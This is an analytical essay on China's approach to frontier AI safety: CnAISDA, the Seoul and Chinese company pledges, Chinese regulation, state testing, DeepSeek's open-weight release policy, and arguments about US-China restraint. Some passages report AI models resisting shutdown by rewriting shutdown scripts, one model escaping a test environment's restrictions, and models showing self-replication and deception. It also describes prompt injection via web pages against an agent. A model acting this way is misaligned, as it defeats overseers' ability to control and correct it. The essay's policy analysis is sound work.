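The number of these events can exaggerate how many people are involved. Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London, and he, Zeng and Xue all help to lead China's new AI safety association. Statements signed by the same few people are not independent evidence of elite opinion. The newsletter AI Safety in China observed that official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions at the 2025 World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI and didn't address its safety. It concluded that experts, not yet top leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risk there.

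### A safety institute without staff

Several governments have created AI safety institutes to study dangerous models and compare results. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), began on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, but that is when the Carnegie Endowment published its study of the association.

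CnAISDA's leaders are well connected. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been its main public spokesperson, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. But Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Like Canada and France, China relied on existing institutions, with Tsinghua University as the hub of a loose structure, whereas Britain and the United States built new bodies inside government. The lack of staff and money, though, makes it hard for CnAISDA to do work of its own.

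CnAISDA's lack of a Chinese-language website suggests that it isn't meant to change what Chinese developers do, since it would need to address them in Chinese. Elmgren and colleagues describe it as a platform for engaging with foreigners, and the Carnegie Endowment similarly thought that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. Many observers had expected the Party's 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system to lead to a body that tested frontier models. If CnAISDA later took on a supervisory role at home, that would be better evidence of the leadership's concern than anything it does abroad.

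An NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government supports CnAISDA, which makes it a more authoritative partner for foreigners than any single university could be. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". China had stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement on thresholds nine months earlier, but the document suggests that it probably wasn't rejecting the idea itself. At the 2025 World AI Conference, CnAISDA's panels discussed how countries might verify an agreement, which was probably a new subject to many in the audience.

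Technical methods have spread between countries through CnAISDA's members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, testing software from Britain's safety institute, to look for dangerous abilities in Chinese and foreign models. Using the same software makes it easier for each side to understand the other's results.

American policy has made some of this contact harder. In March 2025 the United States put another CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which bars Americans from trading with an organisation or transferring technology to it. Conversation remains legal but, as Elmgren and colleagues point out, the boundary between conversation and technology transfer is unclear in a technical field, and researchers may avoid contact to be safe.

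### Two company pledges compared

On the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu is the only Chinese company listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and he doesn't think they stayed out for lack of interest. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's notice on the commitments (2024). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American testing group METR, also counts the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax as signatories, but it doesn't list them or Zhipu among the companies that had published the safety framework signatories promised.

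In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced a similar pledge by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, was not among the first 17.

Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one because the two had so many similarities, including some identical phrases. Both sets of companies promised to have testers try to make their models do harmful things, which is called red-teaming, and to tell the public what the models can and can't do. The two texts differ most on the most serious dangers. The table compares the wording published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with that of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024).

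| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Level of danger | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain them with examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Monitoring | Check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is | Outline how to identify and reduce risks |
| Going further | Develop and deploy only if the company judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold | No condition |
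| Stopping | "In the extreme", do not develop or deploy the model at all | No clause |
| Timing of tests | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before release or an update |
| Open models | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The Chinese companies didn't commit to any particular response if a model failed to meet a baseline, though a baseline could work like a threshold. A baseline is ordinarily a minimum standard, and a company whose product falls short improves it and tries again. Under the Seoul text, a company has to decide in advance which dangers it would not accept and what it would do on reaching them. Suppose tests show that a half-trained model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that no safeguard reliably prevents this. A Seoul signatory that had set a threshold for this danger would have promised to abandon the model.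 A company that had signed only the Chinese pledge would have to manage the risk somehow, but could finish training.

The Seoul promise also has weaknesses. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, judges whether its safeguards have brought the risk below them, and may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. Outsiders could hold Zhipu to the promise only after it had published a threshold. The commitment to stop if the risk stays above a threshold is still a serious concession on paper, because it covers development as well as release.

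Singer suggests that red lines would have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after a regulatory crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. This explanation is plausible, and discouraging for anyone who hopes for mutual restraint. It implies that Chinese companies could promise tests and transparency, which fit a policy of growth, but not red lines, the one measure that would sometimes require them to hold back.

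CnAISDA members reissued the pledge in July 2025 with a new commitment on international cooperation. Elmgren and colleagues found that it put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. But the companies that signed in 2024 had promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and the 2025 version replaced that phrase with a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. Misuse comes from people, and the revised text has no equivalent passage on systems that escape control, nor any clause on stopping.

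Elmgren and colleagues found DeepSeek's absence from the second round conspicuous. A reader commented on their article that no company had yet signed the new text, which was only a plan for follow-up work, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they were carrying out the first pledge. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

### How expert agreement might reach governments

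The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 saw Cold War cooperation as a reason for hope. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) quotes their claim that cooperation between scientists and governments then "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". One case that fits is the 1958 conference in Geneva, where experts from both blocs worked out how monitoring stations could detect nuclear tests. Five years later their governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections.

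The 1958 case supports a modest version of the scientists' claim. Experts can show that a limit is technically possible, which helps governments that already want one, but they can't make a government accept inspectors. The comparison is also limited because the 1958 experts went to Geneva at their governments' request, while the scientists in the AI dialogues set their own agenda.

There is some evidence that Chinese officials listen. On the second day of the Beijing dialogue, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account comes from the organisers' side, and expressing enthusiasm didn't commit the officials to anything. Six months later, TC260 published Framework 1.0, which warns about AI that copies itself and tries to seize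 control. This overlaps closely with the red lines on replication and power-seeking, but researchers had written about these dangers for years, so TC260's drafters could have taken them from many places. The framework also describes the danger as the scientists did but doesn't include their ban.

The influence of company pledges on Chinese law is better documented. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the AI Industry Alliance made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge. Singer found that these recommendations became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He thought the December 2024 pledge might foreshadow regulation in the same way.

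That precedent is encouraging for testing and transparency, but less so for limits on development. Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes affect what people see online, which the CAC already wanted to control, but no comparably powerful agency in China has an interest in making companies abandon a promising model. Even if regulators turned the December 2024 pledge into law word for word, a company that found its model too dangerous to contain would have no duty to stop developing it.

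## Does China hold back AI development at home?

Chinese companies need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before they can offer a chatbot to the public, and getting it depends mostly on what the chatbot will say. No binding Chinese rule limits how capable a model a company may train, and the government's main AI plan aims to get the technology into use quickly. Chinese developers move more slowly than they would like mainly because they are short of chips.

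### What the rules control

The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that produce text, images or other content for the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its *anquan* risks and file its algorithm with the CAC. The measures exempt developers who don't offer their model to the public. A lab could therefore train a model that can break into computer networks and use it internally for a year without asking for approval under these rules.

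An early draft would have gone further and controlled training. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that officials wanted all training data to comply with the government's information controls. Early Chinese models drew on open-source ones such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on Reddit and other sites with material that China censors. The rule would have set Chinese companies back by months, and it never took effect. Beijing cares more about political content than about almost any other AI risk, so if it wouldn't accept that delay for censorship, a similar delay to prevent loss of control would need very strong backing.

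Enforcement has followed the same priorities. In a campaign that began in April 2025, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products within about two months, including unregistered services and apps that "undress" people in photographs. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba described the filing system as opaque to developers and warned that exemptions for open-source AI could be risky if nobody monitored them.

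The table lists the other main rules. The last two rows are official guidance and planning, which influence companies and officials but aren't laws.

| Rule | What it requires | Main target | Does it cover dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Assessment and filing of public services | Banned content, unregistered services | Barely; internal models are exempt |
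| Ethics review rules (2023) | Committee approval for sensitive research | Research institutions and companies | Some highly autonomous systems |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content | Deepfakes and other unmarked material | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | No new duties for AI developers | The government's own policy | Only a general call to monitor risks |
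| Emergency planning (2025) | Preparation for AI incidents | Officials and service providers | Yes, once something has gone wrong |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Developers of agents | Partly |

The labelling rules apply to text, sound and video. Android Headlines' *DeepSeek will now label all AI* describes notices at the start of a text or in a video's playback area, and technical markers hidden in the file. These help people recognise a fake, but a model can still be dangerous even if all its output is labelled.

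Ethics review comes closest to regulating development, because a committee can object while research is still under way. Lee notes that the science ministry helped issue the trial rules for these reviews. Institutions doing sensitive research must set up a committee of at least seven people. Outside experts must also review certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. But the committee usually belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews, which weakens its oversight.

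The amended Cybersecurity Law gives AI its own article, which supports research, training data and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethical norms and risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the article added no new legal requirements. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety risks among the hazards officials should prepare for. The plan is good evidence that the government considers a serious AI accident possible, but preparing for an accident doesn't slow AI developers down.

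The leadership endorsed both safeguards and faster development at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. Xi Jinping warned that AI brought risks never encountered before, and called for much the same safeguards he would recommend to foreign governments in Shanghai a year later. But he also told his colleagues to concentrate national resources on mastering advanced chips and basic software. Study sessions do not create rules, but officials learn from them what the leadership considers important. This one showed that China's top leaders shared the concern about risk, and that Xi saw no conflict between addressing it and developing AI faster.

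### Agents, companions and state testing

The rules on AI agents are the most relevant to loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines in May 2026 that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August, a Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

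Officials have preferred to make agents safer rather than keep them off the market. In March 2026, the emergency-response centre CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw, a popular agent, into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published advice titled the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The title suggests the ministry expected people to keep using the agent.

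Regulators can be stricter when the harm is easy to see. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes how they banned AI romantic partners for minors but softened other parts of the same rules for industry. The article also covers a report on agent risks that proposed eight new standards, six of them priorities for the next year or two. The report focused mostly on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

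State-backed testing is moving towards frontier risks. Concordia AI reported that CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, added them to its safety benchmark in February 2026. But Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, described another state-led benchmark that July as a response to concerns such as data leaks and made-up answers. CAICT found high risks in Chinese models in its 2025 tests but kept most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This anonymity makes it hard for customers to avoid dangerous models.

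The pace may be slow partly because officials don't expect the worst dangers soon. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, AI Safety in China reported. The think tank was more worried about existing coding models, most of which lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

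### The push to use AI everywhere

The State Council released its "AI Plus" plan on 26 August 2025. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists the plan's six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) reports that the plan's targets for the penetration rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" are above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan's goal for 2035 is for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

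These targets measure how widely people use AI, so China could meet them with better versions of existing models. But they also give officials a reason to approve riskier uses, such as an agent with access to a factory's machines or a hospital's records, which can do more damage than a chatbot. Lee adds that local officials want to show results by building computing infrastructure and demonstrating adoption.

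The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) also supports the industry that builds frontier models, and stresses the value of a thriving open-source ecosystem. In manufacturing, officials will select 1,000 companies as examples for others to follow, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The same document promises to strengthen safety and security governance but sets no comparable numerical target.

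Separately, China's armed forces want to build AI into weapons, planning and command, a goal they call "intelligentization" (智能化). The 2019 defence white paper made it a formal objective. Lee finds little evidence of arguments for restraint in public military doctrine. Armies seldom publish such arguments, and the American Action Plan also treats AI as a military asset, so this doesn't set China apart. Even so, a Chinese leader who wanted to limit frontier AI would probably have to overrule the generals.

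### What Chinese laboratories test, and what they publish

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has written the most demanding Chinese rules for frontier models. Its framework defines "yellow lines", which give early warning of a danger, and "red lines", which mark an intolerable one. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The December 2024 pledge by 17 companies has no clause about suspending either.

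*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication and deception. The testers could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical dangers.

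More recent results are worse. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI also tested a DeepSeek model that autumn. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safety filters and 12% of the time with them. The higher figure is more relevant for a model that anybody can download, because the filters run on the company's servers.

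Chinese companies have done poorly in outside safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, when the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. In December 2025 both received a D, the same as the American companies Meta and xAI, and Alibaba received a D-minus. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that tests its models but doesn't publish the results scores badly.

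Chinese companies disclose very little about safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that nine leading Chinese companies released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 of those models had a published safety result of their own, and nine of those results were available by launch. The count includes models from years when hardly anyone tested for frontier risks, so the percentage probably understates current practice. But nine results by launch would be very few even if they all came from the most recent year.

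Some Chinese companies test their models without publishing the results. Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post in 2025 that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks, though Digitimes noted that its scope and timing were unknown. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit, said in the Digitimes article that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. She said Chinese companies keep quiet because the authorities watch them closely and bad news could damage market confidence. Her explanation is plausible, so their silence isn't evidence that they are indifferent to safety, but foreign governments can't give China credit for tests they don't know about.

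Safety work in China is growing all the same. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most research groups are at universities. In October, ByteDance set up a department to make sure that models follow human intentions and safety limits. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) called it the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that the company began by recruiting ten researchers. That is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size.

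### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing its best models

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that could stop it from releasing the weights of its most capable models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分"门槛"*, reports that the company's definition of loss of control includes models that resist changes to their goals, seek power, or create and improve other AI systems. Before a release, evaluators assess what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators repeat the tests without the safety filters.

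DeepSeek then compares the model with its rivals in each of the four areas.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest downloadable model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but behind the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
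| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented proof of a safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek's policy does fairly well on the tests for a credible signal, because it is specific, binds the company itself and could require a real sacrifice. But outsiders can't check the safety margin, since DeepSeek relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, the minimum in the national ethics rules, and they come mainly from the company's departments.

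A model's tier also depends on how it compares with its rivals. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is as good at cyberattacks as any closed model, which puts it in L3. If an American company releases a stronger one a month later, DeepSeek's model drops to L2 without becoming any less dangerous. This is defensible because one more dangerous model adds little harm when people can already get an equally dangerous one. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful would set the standard for the rest. The red lines are the only real defence against that, and they depend on DeepSeek's judgement.

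DeepSeek's policy restrains release much more than development. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company will not go ahead with a release if it judges the risk unacceptable. Neither Yicai Global nor Zhao mentions a condition under which DeepSeek would stop training.

By then, two American companies had gone further and delayed training. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, compared DeepSeek's policy with OpenAI's announcement on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet safety standards. Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. Both companies gave up development time, though this was easier for them as leaders, and neither delay committed the US government to anything. Liu also cautioned that companies' own safety promises remain untested where they conflict with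 commercial interests.

### Is China racing towards human-level AI?

Some analysts argue that China is competing mainly to spread AI through its economy, not to reach AGI first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes this to shortages in the industry and Beijing's policy focus. AI Plus fits the argument well, since its headline targets are about adoption. The state think tank's view that AGI-related dangers are unlikely soon also fits, because a government that doesn't expect AGI has little reason to rush to build it.

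China's spending also suggests that it is not racing to reach AGI first. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a comparison in which the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. A country determined to get there first would probably try to spend more than a ninth of what its rival does, although American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy.

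China's leading developers fit this picture less well. DeepSeek describes itself as "a research team dedicated to exploring AGI", and it was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with backing from Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reported that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's most advanced model on a ranking for one kind of programming, a first for a Chinese model. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and argued that the Party treats AI as an instrument of great-power competition. That may be true, but a government can compete through factories, exports and cheap models without trying to be the first to build AGI.

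The Chinese government's published plans therefore seem mostly consistent with the claim that China isn't racing, but at least one of the country's most important companies does seem to be racing. The government doesn't restrain such companies, and its campaign to promote AI adoption creates customers for them. Beijing could change its plans quickly if AI began to give the United States a clear military advantage.

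A Chinese focus on adopting AI might make mutual restraint easier to negotiate, because a government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals would lose little by agreeing to cap the largest training runs. For the same reason, its agreement would be weaker evidence of how much it was willing to give up for safety.

### Slower by choice, or for lack of chips?

Chinese developers would like to go faster but are short of computing power. Almost every AI researcher whom contributors to Lawfare met in China complained of having too little of it to train and run models. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American.

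DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang also report his estimate that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. At that ratio, a training run that needs 100,000 Nvidia chips would need 400,000 from Huawei, which can't yet make enough. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all.

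Lawfare reported that a joint American and British evaluation put Kimi K3 only about six months behind the American frontier. Both estimates can be right, because Liang was talking about computing power, and Chinese companies may get more out of each chip. He was also speaking to investors, and a shortage is a good argument for more money. But Chinese developers are trying to close even a six-month lag. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is working around its shortage of computing power, in part with large clusters of Huawei chips.

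The chip shortage makes Chinese restraint difficult to detect. If a Chinese company trains a smaller model than its American rivals, an observer can't tell whether it was being careful or lacked the chips. Beijing's requests for looser export controls are better evidence of what it wants, because a government that welcomed the slower pace would have less reason to make them. Beijing might still accept a limit if the United States accepted one too.

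The shortage also affects how Chinese experts think about open weights. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the most advanced models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them on a dangerous scale. The United States has enough computing power, but it already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is weaker when applied to a criminal group that rents chips for a week, and it will weaken further as chips improve and developers make smaller models equally capable.

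The Chinese decisions that look most like voluntary restraint concern who gets access to a model after it is built. In 2026 Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers only have to register basic open-source technology, that frontier technology face security assessments and export controls, and that the most sensitive technology, in principle, not be published. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any model weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

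China's commerce ministry talked with leading companies about foreign access to their models, and one option discussed was barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang report that officials at those meetings also suggested treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence, a sign that protecting valuable technology was at least part of the purpose. Draft export controls followed, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open weights.

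None of these measures would make a Chinese company train a less capable model. China would show that kind of restraint only if a developer with the chips for a larger training run chose to wait, or if a regulator told it to wait.

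## Why did some researchers see grounds for hope, and how strong is their argument?

Most researchers who drew hope from China's signals in 2025 and 2026 expected less than mutual restraint. They thought Beijing was ready to discuss the dangers of AI seriously, compare safety methods and perhaps agree to forbid a few things. Those who wanted both countries to stop building the most powerful systems relied less on these signals than on the idea that any government would stop once it understood the danger.

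### What the hopeful researchers expected

Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that tracks Chinese safety work. In his 2025 Time article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, he disputed the argument that America can neglect safety because China does. He cited the Politburo study session, the crackdown on unregistered products, and the fact that China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years combined. He also quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who had said at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence without control of the brakes. Tse regretted that the two governments had not met again after their talks in May 2024. In *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed cooperation on shared red lines, risk management and emergency protocols. None of this is a forecast that China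 would pause, and Ding's remark suggests the opposite, because it treats safety as a way to develop AI faster.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made a bolder claim about Beijing's attitude. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, they saw "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks, including with the United States". But they assumed the rivalry would continue, and hoped that a better understanding of China's strategy would keep it within safe bounds.

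Yoshua Bengio wanted China and the United States to agree that their companies would test AI for dangers such as cyberattacks, and later biological weapons, and not deploy AI that would make them possible (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on international cooperation*). He considered cooperation inevitable but possibly slow. In the same interview, he noted that almost 20 years passed between the first nuclear weapons and the negotiations of the early 1960s (CEOInterviews, *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents*, 2026). He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that a treaty between countries that don't trust each other would need more research on verification.

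MIRI wants a complete halt to the development of superintelligence, but it was careful not to overstate what China had offered. Its memo on China's signals finds a consistent willingness "to engage on global AI governance" since at least 2017, which is much less than a willingness to halt. MIRI's researchers wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, didn't rely on anything China had said when they argued in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that countries would sign a ban if they understood the threat.

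Sheehan and Singer only weakly count as hopeful. In October 2025 they wrote that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety language that had until then been mostly symbolic, but they saw no preparation for an international agreement.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, came closest to connecting China's signals with mutual restraint. Before the talks planned for September 2026, it urged the two governments to discuss loss of control and explicitly consider how to moderate the speed of frontier AI development. It expected no treaty, but thought it would be foolish not to explore the opportunity. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* made a more modest proposal for regular exchanges, without negotiation, about how each side assesses and reduces particular risks.

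Others saw little cause for hope. In a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson found "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" and described both the companies and the two superpowers as being in "barely controlled" races (Ferguson, 2026). Sarah Kreps, a technology-policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but she thought their belief in AI's competitive value made aggressive joint action very difficult.

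### Would the Party build something it couldn't control?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, thinks self-interest could be enough to produce restraint. Rulers want to stay in power, and an AI that is more capable than people and that nobody knows how to control would take power from whoever built it. Rulers who understand this will neither build such a system nor let anyone else do so. The argument seems to fit the Chinese Communist Party especially well, because the Party tolerates so little outside its control. In CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), Tegmark said that smarter-than-human AI could weaken the Party's hold on the country.

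Tegmark's October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* calls the contest a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose if either reaches the finish line. He proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards for AI for its own benefit, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that people can control, but would have to hold back AGI until they could give quantitative guarantees of its safety. The United States and China could later harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them. One advantage of this plan is that neither government has to trust the other before starting.

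Leaders may accept the danger and still gamble. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might go ahead if it believed AI had a 95% chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A government that weighed these outcomes would proceed unless it considered human extinction more than 19 times as bad as winning was good. MIRI's researchers say many experts put the risk at 10%, which would lower that ratio to nine. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the true risk is so close to certainty that there is no real chance of winning to weigh against it. If leaders believed that, the argument from self-interest would be almost impossible to rebut, but most experts don't believe it, and politicians are even less likely to.

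Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a related objection in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each would be tempted to break an agreement and race for the lead, and would expect the other to be tempted too.

The best reply distinguishes the belief that AI will be enormously powerful from the belief that nobody will be able to control it. The first belief alone makes racing more attractive, but a government that holds both has nothing to gain from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on a similar condition, finding cooperation "far from unrealistic" if the leading nations come to understand the risks. Miotti (2026) likewise argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest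 in AI that could wipe out humanity.

Chinese official documents give some evidence of the second belief. For example, TC260's Framework 3.0 describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts. But the Party's desire for control could push it toward restraint or away from it. The Party may trust its own ability to shut AI systems down, and it may fear an AI controlled by Americans more than an AI that nobody controls.

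The American case is an even bigger problem for Tegmark's argument. American leaders don't want to lose power to a machine either, yet in 2025 they set out to develop AI faster. Tegmark would answer that they hadn't yet understood the danger, which is plausible. But then his argument is mainly a forecast of what leaders in both countries will come to believe, and it gives little evidence of what either would have agreed to in 2025.

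Slowing down might require giving up less than governments fear. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about "Plan A", his scheme for an agreed slowdown. Under the plan, change would still feel faster than in any earlier period of history, but only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. A similar figure for China would do little to reassure the Chinese Communist Party, which worries about social stability.

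### Stronger words about losing control

Chinese officials have also spoken about losing control of AI more often and at higher levels. The earliest official warning quoted in MIRI's memo came from Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025, Ding said that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. By July 2026, Xi was calling for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". TC260's frameworks became more detailed over the same period. People who find this encouraging expect policy to follow what officials say.

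Zhang's speech shows that some of the trend is less impressive than it looks. His image of a stop button was about as strong as any that Chinese officials used later, and he used it before China had published its first framework. Later statements differed mostly in that they came from higher-ranking speakers and included more technical detail. Both changes matter, because Chinese officials pay far more attention to Xi than to an ambassador, and regulators need technical detail to write tests.

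In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment planned to watch how seriously top Chinese leaders engaged with frontier safety at the Shanghai conference the following month, and whether concrete commitments followed. This was a fair test, and Chinese leaders partly passed it on engagement but did poorly on commitments. Premier Li Qiang warned of dangers at the conference, but only one of the 13 points in its action plan was mainly about safety, and the company pledge that CnAISDA members reissued had no clause on stopping.

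Company behaviour was another reason for doubt. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, said that DeepSeek had documented no safety testing before it published the weights of its V3.2 model, and that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. DeepSeek has since published a risk policy, which partly answers the second criticism.

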